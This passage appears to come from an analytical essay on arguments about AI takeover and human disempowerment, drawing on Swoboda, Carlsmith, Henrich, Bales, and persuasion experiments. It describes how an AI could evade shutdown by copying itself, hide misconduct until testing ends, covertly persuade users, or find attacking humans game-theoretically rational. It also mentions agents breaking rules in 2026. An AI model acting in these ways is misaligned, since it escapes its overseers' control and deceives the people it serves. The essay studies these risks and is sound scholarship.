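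AI might have a comparable effect on a much larger scale if people mostly stopped writing, arguing and making things for one another. That would be a good reason to protect human teaching and art even if the risk of extinction were zero. If their defenders only warn of extinction, other people may stop caring about them once the warning looks exaggerated. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly think that surveillance, inequality and the decline of the free press are unlikely to be existential harms but are still extremely serious, and they compare them to the exploitation and harsh working conditions of the Industrial Revolution.

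### Chances to intervene

The remaining objection is that even if AI became far more capable than people and had goals that conflicted with theirs, people would have many chances to stop it before it could destroy them. Swoboda and colleagues collect several versions of this objection. The psychologist Steven Pinker wrote that the way to deal with a malevolent, all-powerful and tamperproof computer is "don't build one". Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't notice what was happening and turn the computers off. By 2023, however, he was warning of an existential risk himself, mainly from misuse.

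The AI researcher Blake Richards and three colleagues gave a more detailed version of this argument in 2023. They said that a superintelligence would depend on people for its electricity, chips and data centres, and so would want to preserve humanity, much as people want to preserve the plants that produce their oxygen. They added that it could do without people only in a fully automated economy, and that people could stop at many points on the way to building one.

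Swoboda and colleagues put these ideas together as the "checkpoints for intervention" argument. Its first premise is that a superintelligence could come to threaten humanity only by passing several checkpoints. The second premise lists five of them. People must:

- build the superintelligence;
- give up control of the resources it runs on;
- automate the whole economy;
- give it access to weapons of mass destruction;
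- fail to shut it down when it becomes a threat.

The third premise is that people have an opportunity to intervene at every checkpoint, and the conclusion is that they are able to prevent the catastrophe. That doesn't show they will prevent it, and the six steps are about what will happen. People can fail to use even repeated opportunities, as many smokers do who never quit despite having the chance to stop before every cigarette.

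Swoboda and colleagues argue that four of the five checkpoints come too late, because the superintelligence already exists by then. It could make money on the financial markets, persuade or impersonate people, and break into military networks without being granted access. It could also copy itself to many places and become so embedded in power grids and banks that shutting it down would do great harm. The first checkpoint is more promising, but people would have to recognise a dangerous system while they were still building it and then agree to stop. In 2023, an open letter asked AI companies to pause development for six months, and no leading lab did.

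Much of their criticism of the later checkpoints follows from Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, which they adopt. A system that greatly exceeds humans at nearly everything, including planning and persuasion, could probably get past most safeguards. But the definition doesn't show that such a system will appear before weaker ones have caused enough trouble to make people cautious. The system would also still depend on human workers, as Richards and colleagues describe, because breaking into a bank would get it money but not a working chip factory. With enough money, it might pay people to run the factory without telling them whom they were working for. This dependence is therefore a better reason to doubt extinction than to doubt disempowerment, since an AI system that needs human workers has a reason to keep them alive but not to let them make decisions.

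Carlsmith's argument includes a section on correction, between the first serious damage from misaligned AI and the permanent disempowerment of humanity. Early failures could act as "warning shots". Suppose an AI agent steals from a bank and the bank catches it. The bank would shut it down, regulators would investigate, other banks would check their own agents, and researchers would look for the cause. If every failure led to responses like these, the next would be less likely, creating a corrective feedback loop.

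Such loops exist in other industries. After the 2010 "flash crash" on the American stock market, in which automated trading probably played a part, regulators introduced curbs, including automatic halts in trading. The self-driving car company Cruise was more aggressive than its rival Waymo and had a worse safety record. It lost its licence, fell behind and prepared to shut down. Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to filter out dangerous AI in a similar way. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its makers would redesign it long before anyone put it in charge of a factory.

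They also describe a case where correction has mostly failed. Critics blame the algorithms that choose what people see on social media for many social ills, but it is hard to prove which harms they caused, and researchers still disagree. Regulators have been slow to act, while competition from TikTok has pushed other companies to rely on the algorithms more. Correction worked better with self-driving cars because a crash is visible, investigators can usually trace its cause, and the company's reputation suffers at once.

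Misaligned AI could be harder to correct than either. A robot that steals paperclips in a test is easy to catch, but a more capable system might behave well until the tests were over. If its makers punished only the misconduct they detected, they might teach it to hide misconduct better. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem, and point out that developers can inspect a system's internals and layer several defences. Carlsmith lists competition and deception among the main risk factors, and considers how quickly AI will improve. If AI improves much faster than people can investigate failures and pass laws, another failure may occur before they have dealt with the previous one.

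Gradual disempowerment would be harder still to interrupt, because it might never produce a crash for anyone to investigate. Each step, such as a company replacing a clerk or a ministry delegating a decision, might look like an improvement. Jedlička expects people to resist anyway, but to do so in time, enough of them would have to recognize that many apparent improvements added up to a loss.

The checkpoints argument is therefore a good reply to anyone who thinks catastrophe is inevitable, but it leaves steps 4 and 6 unproved. Whether people will use the opportunities they have is a political question, and the record so far is mixed. People who see AI as a normal technology and people who reject that view both support rules on transparency, independent audits and legal protection for safety researchers. In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that the United States government had yet to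 take concrete action on any of them.

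## Whether being surpassed means losing control

People who think AI will take control from humans often argue that language or intelligence put humans in charge of the planet, so humans will lose that position once something else surpasses them in that capability. They assume, without saying so, that human control still depends on the capability that produced it. They also assume that it depends on humans having more of that capability than anything else does, though a high level of it might be enough.

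Something that helped a society develop may no longer be needed to sustain it. Coal made Britain the first industrial country, but Britain had found other sources of power by the time it closed its last coal-fired power station in 2024. Language is harder to replace than a sceptic might hope. Courts, markets and armies still depend on people talking and writing to each other every day, and nobody has found a substitute. If everyone suddenly lost the ability to use words, civilisation would probably collapse within weeks.

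People who are surpassed can still do everything they could do before. Suppose a village has one baker, and a better one opens across the road. The old baker's bread is as good as ever, and the villagers eat better. The old baker may still go out of business, because the two compete for the same customers. If the new shop had opened a hundred miles away, it would not have affected the old baker's business.

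A relative loss becomes an absolute one when what people get depends on how they rank against a rival. In war, for example, an army that was strong enough last year may be too weak once the neighbouring country has doubled its own. Lawsuits and elections also work this way, but teaching a child to read mostly doesn't. Step 3 is therefore most plausible where people have to win control in a contest. Even there, the better AI has to be on the other side, since someone whose own lawyer uses it gains an advantage.

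It is unclear from history whether humans needed to be the best at language to dominate the planet or only good at it, because no other species has been able to talk during their dominance. Fields where people are still skilled but no longer the best provide better evidence.

### Accumulated culture

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich doubts that individual brainpower explains the rise of humans. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), he argues that the rise came from accumulated culture. People copy useful skills from others, add small improvements and pass them on, until a group knows far more than any member could work out in a lifetime. He cites an experiment that compared two-year-old children with chimpanzees and orangutans. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on problems about space, quantity and cause, but they were much better at learning from someone who showed them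 what to do.

One of Henrich's examples is the expedition of Robert Burke and William Wills, who starved in the Australian interior in 1861. The Yandruwandha people, who lived there, ate a fern called nardoo and prepared it in a way that made it safe. The explorers ate large amounts of it but skipped some of the steps in preparing it, and they grew weaker. They were no less intelligent than the Yandruwandha, but they lacked what the Yandruwandha had learned over many generations.

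If Henrich is right, a distinctive capability still explains human dominance, but it belongs to large groups of people who learn from one another. An AI system that writes or reasons better than any single person has not yet outdone the group, and may even help it by giving people better things to copy. Defenders of step 3 can reply that AI might eventually lead in cumulative learning too, perhaps by more than it leads in intelligence. AI models start from much of what humanity has written down, and thousands of copies can work on one problem and share what they find almost at once. Henrich's account therefore changes which capability the premise is about, but does not weaken the premise much.

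Henrich also describes an absolute loss. In the 1820s, an epidemic killed many of the older members of an isolated Inuit group in north-western Greenland. The survivors no longer knew how to make kayaks or bows, and they went without until other Inuit reached them about 40 years later and taught them again. They lost these skills because the people who had them died before passing them on, not because another group had surpassed them. On this account, a break in teaching threatens a society's skills more than a more capable rival does.

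### Chess and Go

Computers overtook the top human chess players in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, and the top Go players in 2016, when AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best in the world. People still play both games. Chess.com announced its 100 millionth member in December 2022. Federations still hold world championships between humans, and they punish players who consult a computer.

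Professional Go players also improved. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin and colleagues (2023) used a program stronger than any human to judge more than 5.8 million moves professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They found that players made significantly better moves after AlphaGo appeared, and tried more moves nobody had played before. In *How Does AI Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Choi and colleagues studied about 750,000 moves from around that time and found the greatest improvement among younger players and early in the game, where players are least certain what to do.

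Both studies use a machine's evaluation to measure the quality of a move. That is sensible because the machine plays better than professionals do, but it means that they no longer have the final say on how to play well, even though they still control the game. Some struggled with this. Lee retired in 2019, saying that even if he became the best player in the world, there was an entity that could not be defeated.

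Computers have clearly surpassed people at these games without people losing control, but control is easy to keep in such cases. A federation can keep computers out because the contest exists for the players, and hardly anything outside the game depends on who wins.

### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematics matters more to people outside the field, and AI overtook humans there much faster. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid motion and is one of seven problems with a million-dollar prize. The work took 88 hours, according to The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field*. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about prime numbers that had been open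 since 1859. According to Mint's *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics*, hundreds of long-standing problems have been solved since September.

People chose these questions and, to some extent, directed the work. In *Transformation*, a weekly column on mathematics and AI, Kakaes writes that 10,000 AI agents directed by mathematicians at OpenAI solved Navier–Stokes. The Cornell mathematician Steven Strogatz thought Alpöge played a central part in telling Claude which ideas to explore. In a news report quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, he compared the pair to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse. Alpöge wrote that Claude had "far outpaced" him near the finish.

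But more and more of the mathematicians who direct AI systems work for AI companies. In the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, 16 researchers warned that questions suited to AI may get priority as these companies become more involved in research. They added that tight university budgets push mathematicians to work with the companies, according to The Indian Express' *Why hundreds of mathematicians have backed a declaration against unchecked AI use*.

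The protest grew after Navier–Stokes. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) presents a declaration by 25 Fields medalists, including Tao. They accept that AI can now solve major problems, but object that a solution is only a proxy for what mathematicians want, which is to understand why something is true. In the past, a solution to a famous problem was a sure sign of new ideas, and other mathematicians spent years discussing and simplifying those ideas until a student could learn them from a textbook. The signatories fear that companies will produce true-or-false answers faster than anyone can absorb them, and that the "human transmission chain between mathematicians" will break. Henrich's Inuit lost their kayaks because of a similar break in transmission.

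The signatories write that the outcome will depend largely on "the decisions of the humans in control of this new technology", and they do not say that AI has taken over mathematics. But they plainly think they have lost some control themselves, because companies with different goals now decide which famous problems to work on and when to announce the results. This gives some support to a weaker version of step 3, in which control passes from the people who were best at something to the people who own the AI that surpassed them.

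Other mathematicians expect to adapt. Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) includes one by Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, who predicts that the medallists' objections will age badly. He notes that some human proofs were already too long for any one person to absorb fully, and that interpreting an AI system's output may take many mathematicians working together. Nguyen works for one of the companies concerned, but he is right about the human proofs. His example, the classification of finite simple groups, took decades and runs to thousands of pages.

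Mathematicians have also shown, in one small case, that they can still change how AI is used in their field. In August, students at the California Institute of Technology planned a "Mathathon", in which a hundred teams would use AI to attack open problems. Anthropic and OpenAI each pledged a million dollars in computing credits or a matching sum. Thousands of people who objected to how the companies were using AI signed an open letter against the event. Within two months, after Tao and a Caltech professor brought the two sides together, the students had changed the task to finding new proofs of old results, including some that are long and hard to understand. OpenAI and Anthropic both left the project, and a nonprofit that Tao leads and a trading firm replaced them, as Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported in October.

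Machines now do some of the checking of proofs. In 2026, a Claude model proved Valiant's conjecture that a certain calculation has no efficient shortcut. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* quotes Anthropic's statement that no human mathematician had checked the proof. The program Lean had checked it. Lean confirms that every step follows from the ones before, and fatigue doesn't affect it as it does a human referee. But it can't confirm that the statement in its code is the one people meant to prove, so someone has to compare the two. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge made this comparison for Navier–Stokes and found that OpenAI's Lean code did not correspond to the paper published with it, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, and OpenAI said its models might have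 found two different proofs.

Length is a bigger difficulty for people. CNA's *From solving to ‘digesting’* estimates that the Riemann proof runs to roughly 250,000 pages. A mathematician reading ten pages a day would need nearly 70 years to finish it. Brian Conrad of Stanford called it outrageous that Alpöge had released a proof he did not fully understand. Lean lets people know that the hypothesis is true before any of them can explain why. That is enough for an engineer who wants to use the result, but it does not achieve what the medallists say mathematics is for.

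People also disagree about who should get credit for mathematics done with AI. By late November, about half of new mathematics papers disclosed some contribution from AI, according to Quanta's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026). The Leiden Declaration reserves authorship for humans, OpenAI signs papers as a company, and Anthropic lists Claude as the author. Most publishers do not accept an AI system as an author because it cannot take responsibility for the work, as Computational Complexity's *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026) explains. When that blog named the OpenAI researchers who had prompted and checked an earlier proof, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI objected that the whole company had achieved it. Some mathematicians declined to sign the Leiden Declaration because they would credit an AI system that produced a valid proof. Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship*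 replies that reserving authorship for humans is a political position that cannot be deduced from the concept of an author.

The parties to these disputes over credit are all people or companies. The New York University mathematician Tristan Buckmaster accused OpenAI of copying an approach to Navier–Stokes that he and Alpöge had spent months developing, and OpenAI denied having had access to their work. Credit matters to control because universities use it to decide whom to hire. In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) want universities to rely less on papers and more on talks, oral examinations and mentoring. If universities do this, mathematicians will still decide who becomes a mathematician, even when AI proves most of the theorems.

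### Music

In mathematics AI produces better results than people do, but in music its clearest lead is in quantity. The streaming service Deezer reported in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (October 2026) that it receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. These tracks account for only 1–3% of streams on the service, and even that overstates their audience, because up to 85% of their streams in 2025 were fraudulent, generated by software to collect royalties. If the share were still that high, real listeners' plays of AI tracks would make up less than half a percent of all streams.

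So machine-made culture is in enormous supply but has not yet found much of an audience. This counts against any simple inference from Harari's premise that culture is made of words, or from the idea that whoever makes most of a society's songs and stories will shape what it believes. People can ignore songs and stories they don't want, which then have no influence on them.

However, the figure is low partly because Deezer labels AI tracks and keeps them out of its recommendations. A service that could save money by playing AI music might promote it instead, and many listeners let the service choose what comes next. Deezer's figures show that a company can keep AI music marginal through its recommendations, but not that listeners would reject it if the company promoted it.

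### One persuasive conversation

Persuasion is the capability that matters most to the argument from language, and people compete in it directly. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In the experiments on opinion, each participant first rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. An AI system or a human then tried to persuade them in a text conversation, which typically lasted 14 minutes, and they rated the proposal again. The researchers compared the change in ratings with that of a control group who had chatted with AI about something unrelated to politics.

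The study gave the human debaters a good chance to do well. They included four world champions, chose the proposals that everyone argued about, and could win prizes of up to £1,000.

| Persuader | Preparation | Average shift, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | Three hours of practice | 7.2 |
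| Elite debaters | About eight hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | About eight more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 |
| AI | Instructions to supply information | About 13 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues thought debaters might improve this way, as Go players had by studying a stronger program. The debaters used more facts, but the improvement in their results was too small to rule out chance.

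The AI did lose its advantage over the coached debaters when Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to roughly human length and speed. It normally wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while debaters wrote about 54 words in a minute and a half. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and 12 when slowed. Across all the groups, those who made more claims persuaded more, and inaccurate claims correlated with persuasion about as strongly as accurate ones. Participants were bad at telling accurate claims from inaccurate ones.

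The final experiment tested behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after a conversation. Compared with a control conversation, talking to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, while talking to AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

AI did better in nearly every comparison on the day of the conversations, but most of its effect had faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026. Five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the effect of AI had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9 among those who replied, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. After about four and a half months, the participants who had talked about the charity were no more generous than the control group.

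### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

A second experiment tested a situation closer to what people fear from everyday chatbots. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) studied 3,160 people. For eight weeks, a chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. This moved their opinions by the equivalent of one point, compared with 21 points for a single conversation in which the chatbot openly tried to persuade people.

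The two findings are compatible because a person has to receive a message, which means paying attention to it, and then accept it to be persuaded. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) uses this distinction, which comes from the political scientist John Zaller, to compare chatbots with ordinary campaigning. Someone who has agreed to discuss a policy for 14 minutes receives dozens of claims about it, while someone who wants help with a recipe or a cover letter receives almost none, even from a chatbot secretly instructed to persuade them. That chatbot also has to hide its purpose, so it probably can't pile up facts, which is what AI does best.

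A campaign would face the same difficulty. Suppose it invites a million voters to discuss a policy with AI, and 2% agree. If the AI moves those 20,000 people by 13 points, average opinion among the million moves by about a quarter of a point. If only 1.9 points of the effect remain after ten months, the average has moved by less than a twentieth of a point. Holding the conversations just before a vote would leave less time for the effect to fade, but the campaign would still have to find people willing to take part.

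In two experiments with 19,145 people, reported in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026), leading models persuaded people more than standard campaign advertisements did. But an advertisement takes half a minute and can reach people who never agreed to a debate. Likewise, the hidden chatbot's weak result should not reassure anyone about an AI companion that people talk to for hours about everything they care about, because an eight-week test on one economic policy can't show what years of friendship would do.

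### Testing the prediction about self-interest

These results weaken the reasoning behind Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI won't do much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. AI clearly beat world-champion debaters and professional canvassers, who are trained persuaders. It lost its advantage when it had to write as slowly as a person, which suggests that speed matters in text persuasion, as it does in chess.

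The prediction is less secure but not refuted, because giving a few pence to charity is barely a sacrifice. Nobody has shown that AI is better than professional fraudsters at getting people to hand over their savings, or better than recruiters at getting them to join a cause that will ruin them, and it would be unethical to test either. Narayanan and Kapoor could also argue that AI should be compared with trained people who use AI. The coached debaters had help from AI beforehand but wrote every message themselves. A canvasser who let AI draft the replies might well have matched the AI, but the AI would then have been doing most of the persuading.

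Hackenburg and colleagues also suggest that influence could pass to whoever can afford the best systems, or to the companies that build them, because a company can decide which positions its models will argue for. As in mathematics, control would go to the owner of the most persuasive system rather than to the system itself. If both sides in a referendum use the same company's model, and the company has trained it to decline to make one side's best argument, the campaigns have equal access, but one is at a disadvantage that its staff may never notice.

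Persuasion by AI could also help people with little money. A small charity that can't afford canvassers could use AI to compete with a large one. It would still have to find people who will spend ten minutes talking about its cause, which is harder than getting access to the AI.

A two-point shift on a policy question, ten months later, is much smaller than the change of loyalties that Harari's argument requires. Loyalties have survived skilful preachers and propagandists before, partly because people share them with family and neighbours, whom they talk to more often than to any canvasser.

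### One field at a time

Most of these cases concern a single field, and in each, people around it could still refuse. Chess federations wrote rules against computers. Mathematicians could appeal to universities, publishers and each other. Deezer's managers decided what to recommend, and the people in the experiments went back to friends and newspapers that the researchers hadn't influenced.

All those people had influence because they did work that AI hadn't taken over. Kulveit and colleagues think institutions serve people because they need people's participation, and none of these cases removes that need across a whole society. Suppose AI did most of the work at Deezer, listeners had AI assistants choose their music, and AI made most of the songs. People could still own the company and pay for subscriptions, but they would far less often hear a song and decide whether anyone else should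 hear it. We could infer very little about that world from the 1–3% figure.

The fading of persuasion might also depend on people hearing other opinions. A participant who left the conversation 13 points more in favor of a policy presumably kept hearing from people who disagreed. If the participant's news source, tutor and closest confidant were all AI systems that leaned the same way, the effect might not fade, or might grow. Nobody has tested this. Rival companies have some reason to prevent their systems from all leaning the same way, but a shared fault or a government order could cause it.

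The cases also differ in how long people have had to react. Chess players have lived with stronger machines for almost 30 years, while mathematicians have had a few months. The students now deciding whether to train as mathematicians will affect the field more than any declaration. If most of them leave, AI will go on proving theorems, but in a generation universities may have nobody who can read the new proofs and object when the code doesn't match the paper.

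## Whether powerful AI means powerless humans

Chess federations and mathematicians could still refuse to go along with AI. Step 4 is the claim that if AI systems became powerful anyway, running companies, owning property and inventing most new technology, people would lose most of their own power. Writers on AI takeover have mostly argued that AI could become this powerful, and have said less about why that would make people powerless. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024), the philosopher Adam Bales grants the first claim for the sake of argument and examines the second.

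### Power over people and power to achieve things

Power-over is the ability to make others act as one wishes, as a kidnapper can with a hostage. Power-to is the ability to achieve things oneself, such as crossing a river or earning a living. Anyone who holds power over other people without a right to it leaves them worse off, but power-to need not leave anyone worse off. Bales imagines a researcher who develops a cure for cancer. The researcher gets rich and can do much that was impossible before, and so can the patients who recover.

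A quick argument for step 4 overlooks this difference:

- AI systems will gain power.
- Whenever one party gains power, another loses it.
- So humans will probably lose power.

People usually believe the first premise because of instrumental convergence, the idea that certain means help with almost any goal. Those means, such as money and computers, are forms of power-to, but the second premise is true only of power-over. The meaning of "power" therefore changes between the premises, just as a word changes meaning in the argument about the shopkeeper's calculator.

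The two meanings are easy to mix up. Bales quotes Carlsmith's definition of power as the type of thing that helps many agents pursue many objectives, which is power-to. Yet the abstract of Carlsmith's report says that agents with bad objectives could have reason to seek "power over humans". *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (2024) defines human disempowerment as the loss of "autonomy and dominance", although people could stop dominating other beings and still run their own lives. In *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, Dung makes it an explicit premise that disempowering humanity is useful for a large range of misaligned goals, so AI systems with such goals will try to do it. If Bales is right, that premise needs its own argument, because it doesn't follow from the usefulness of power-to.

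The philosopher Christian Tarsney, who cites Bales, comes closest to a published reply in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025). Tarsney describes friends ordering a pizza. They all like mushrooms and green peppers, but they are so meek that if any of them suggested other toppings, the rest would agree. Each of them therefore has complete power to decide what is on the pizza, without taking any away from the others. But if one insists on anchovies and another refuses them, they can't both have the power to get their way. Tarsney concludes that power-to is at least partly rivalrous when agents want different things and won't defer to each other.

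This makes the cancer cure a rather favorable example. A misaligned AI system is by definition one whose goals conflict with what people want, so takeover arguments concern cases where one party's power-to can limit another's. The extent of that limit depends on what they disagree about. An AI system that wants to prove theorems doesn't conflict with a gardener who wants tomatoes, unless both need the same land or electricity. Tarsney leaves open when seeking power for oneself means taking it from others.

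An AI system could even have the goal of increasing people's power-to. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) proposes an objective based on people's ability to bring about whatever conditions they might want. It builds on an older measure of how much a person's actions affect what happens next. If every button in a lift leads to the same floor, choosing a button gives you no power. The proposal also combines the power of different individuals, which matters because humanity can gain power on average while many people are left behind. *Automatic Authorities* (2024) warns that AI mostly increases the power-to of people who are already privileged.

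### Domination, incapacitation and disenfranchisement

Bales distinguishes three forms of disempowerment, and each can occur without the others.

Domination is illegitimate power over someone. A good basketball coach decides how the players train and where they play, but they have agreed to this and benefit from it, so the coach doesn't dominate them. If AI systems forced every adult to spend an hour a week cleaning server rooms, and otherwise left people and their governments alone, AI would dominate people, but people could still live well and decide where civilisation was going.

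*Digital Domination* (2025) sets out the philosopher Philip Pettit's influential definition, under which one party dominates another if it can interfere in the other's choices at will and with impunity. On this view, a slave whose kindly master never interferes is still unfree, because the master could start at any time. Very powerful AI would almost certainly dominate people in this sense. Bales accepts that AI systems in control of armies and the economy could plausibly make people do what the systems wanted, but he concentrates on whether they would, which is much less clear.

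Incapacitation is the loss of power-to, in particular the ability to build a good life, with food, shelter, friends and something worth doing. Suppose AI-run factories use up all the water in a farming valley. The farmers can no longer live there, even though nobody gives them orders and human governments still decide what happens to the world at large.

Bales uses "disenfranchisement" to mean that humans as a species lose their influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. This would happen if people lived comfortably and chose their own jobs, homes and friends, while AI systems decided which cities to build, what research to do and whether to settle other planets. It would not happen under a human dictator who ruled the whole world, because a human would still be deciding. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes a similar outcome, in which humans stay numerous and prosperous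 but permanently lose any meaningful say in civilisation's direction.

### Useful or dangerous people

Bales offers two arguments that avoid the ambiguity. In the first, AI systems seek power over people because it increases their own power-to. They might seek to use people's labour, or to stop people from shutting them down or building a rival system. Either motive could lead to domination.

Whether domination would lead to the other two forms depends on the scope of the AI systems' goals. A system whose goal is to say within the next minute whether a certain share is worth buying has little reason to control civilisation. A system whose goal is to make as much money as possible, with no limit on how or for how long, might have reason to get as much work as it can out of people. It might also treat even slight interference as a threat, since any interruption would reduce its earnings. AI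 systems with such goals might leave people too little freedom to build good lives, and might also take over the running of civilisation.

The argument also works only if AI is neither too weak nor too strong. Weak systems can't gain power over people, and very strong ones may not seek it, because they can do every job better themselves and people pose no threat to them. Bales calls the range in between the "Goldilocks zone". AI should pass through this range if it improves steadily, but perhaps any system strong enough to overpower humanity would already be too strong to need human labour or be threatened by human resistance. Bales adds that domination might be temporary, ending once people were neither useful nor a threat to the system.

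AI's abilities don't all improve together, which makes it more likely that such a range exists. AI systems now prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for more than a century, yet people still build the chip factories and repair the power lines. A system with such uneven abilities could be strong enough to seize power and still need people to do physical work, a possibility Bales mentions in a note.

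### Force or trade

The first argument leads most directly to disempowerment if force is the best way to get people's labour and keep them from being a threat. Bales doubts that force would always be best. Countries sometimes go to war for what another country produces, but they often buy it instead, because war harms even the winner. An AI system that attacked people would face retaliation from them and from the AI systems they still controlled. If several powerful systems were competing, people might ally with some against others.

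Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, use game theory to study this choice. Their model treats humans and AI as two players, with invented payoffs:

| | AI attacks | AI leaves humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
| **Humans leave AI alone** | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. If the other side attacks, attacking yields 1,000 instead of nothing. If it doesn't, attacking yields 5,000 instead of 3,000. So both attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have had 3,000 each by leaving one another alone.

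Salib and Goldstein propose to change the game by giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. A contract in which each side promised not to destroy the other would be useless, because after a breach there might be no court left to enforce it. But a court could enforce a contract to exchange computing time for a vaccine. In the model, each side gains 3 from every such exchange, so after 1,667 exchanges each has more than the 5,000 it could have won by attacking.

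This result depends on how much less the players value later gains. Salib and Goldstein leave out this discount and say that including it would generally just mean more exchanges are needed, but that is true only if the discount is tiny. If each exchange were worth 1% less than the one before, even an endless series would be worth only 300, and attacking would be worth more. Attacking would also be worth more if each exchange had a 1% chance of being the last. And even when trade is worth more in the long run, each side should still attack if it expects the other to.

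Trade also requires people to have something to offer. Salib and Goldstein argue that they could, because of comparative advantage, the principle that it can be worth hiring someone who is worse at a job than you are. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, but she would lose $500 of work, so she pays an accountant $300 to do it. Similarly, an AI system short of computer chips might pay people to look after its servers so that it could use all its chips for something more valuable. But if it were short of energy, this would fail, because people need energy to live and would use more of it than the AI system to do the same work. Salib and Goldstein accept that such a system might take the world's power supply and let people starve.

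Peace would not guarantee people much influence either. In another of Salib and Goldstein's examples, a war would destroy 20% of all resources, and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. Each can expect 40% from fighting, so both prefer any peaceful division that gives each more than 40%. If AI's chance of winning is instead 90%, it can expect 72% from fighting and humans 8%. Both still prefer peace, but AI will accept only a division that gives it more than 72%. Trade might therefore protect people from violence while AI gained most of the world's wealth and control of the decisions that go with it. Bales also notes that rich countries can use trade to exert power over poorer ones, as critics say China does through its Belt and Road Initiative.

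### When AI leaves people too little

Bales's second argument is that AI systems gain power-to by acquiring resources, which sometimes leaves less for everyone else. This could happen even if the systems aren't trying to get anything from people. A new mining technique may increase the supply of a metal for everyone, but stealing resources or buying up a limited stock of land leaves less for others. AI systems might also use their power in ways that make the world less habitable.

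This argument works even if AI is far too strong to need people or fear them. Bales quotes an extreme version from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who remarks that you are "made out of atoms" that AI could use for something else. But the argument only works if the AI's goals are very wide in scope. Suppose a country generates 1,000 units of electricity and its people need 300 of them. An AI system that needs 10 units to finish its work is no danger to anyone, but one that can always use more electricity and doesn't care about people has a reason to take all 1,000.

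### Earth for humans, the galaxy for AI

Bales describes a stranger case, in which humans keep most of the Earth's resources while AI systems take the rest of the Milky Way and build a civilisation across it. This could happen if the AI systems cared a little about human freedom, or if they cared only about themselves but humans had weapons so destructive that taking the Earth wasn't worth the risk.

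People in this case are not incapacitated, since they have what they need to live well. They are not actively dominated either, because the AI systems don't tell anybody what to do. Under Pettit's definition, whether the AI systems dominate people depends on why they leave the Earth alone. If they do so out of kindness, they still dominate people, as the kindly master does. If they do so because people could retaliate, they can't interfere with impunity, so they might not dominate people even in Pettit's sense.

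Humanity is still disenfranchised, according to Bales, because it has no say in almost everything that civilisation does. He measures the loss against the influence humanity would otherwise have had, and without AI, people might have settled some of those other worlds themselves. This offers a reply to two objections one might raise, that people can't lose a galaxy they never had and that nobody calls Icelanders powerless for having little influence over the rest of the world. Bales accepts that some would refuse to call this disempowerment, and thinks the choice of word depends partly on how bad the outcome is. That may depend in turn on whether the AI civilisation is a good one.

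Step 4 would be true in this case, because humans would have lost most of their ability to shape the course of civilisation. It would also be true if AI took everything and left people to starve. Anyone who argues that disempowerment is a catastrophe therefore has to say which kind they mean.

### How much has to be true

Bales concludes that AI could disempower people in several ways, but that the most radical forms require very strong assumptions. Some AI systems would need wide-ranging goals that people could not keep compatible with human flourishing and that gave the systems reason to seek power. These systems would also need to outnumber people and be much more capable at many relevant tasks, and people would need to give them a good deal of power voluntarily. The outcome would also depend on circumstances, such as whether the systems could gain more by force than by trade. Not all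 of these conditions are necessary for radical disempowerment, and even together they might not be sufficient.

Bales thinks the case for disempowerment is fairly strong if Bostrom and Yudkowsky are right about how capable and ambitious AI will become. But he calls the existing arguments for those assumptions speculative and the question unsettled, and he guesses that AI won't seek power insatiably. Since he wrote in 2024, companies have deployed many agents and given them access to important systems, which makes some of his conditions more plausible. The evidence about how broad AI systems' goals are has changed less, because the agents that broke rules in 2026 were mostly trying to finish a particular job.

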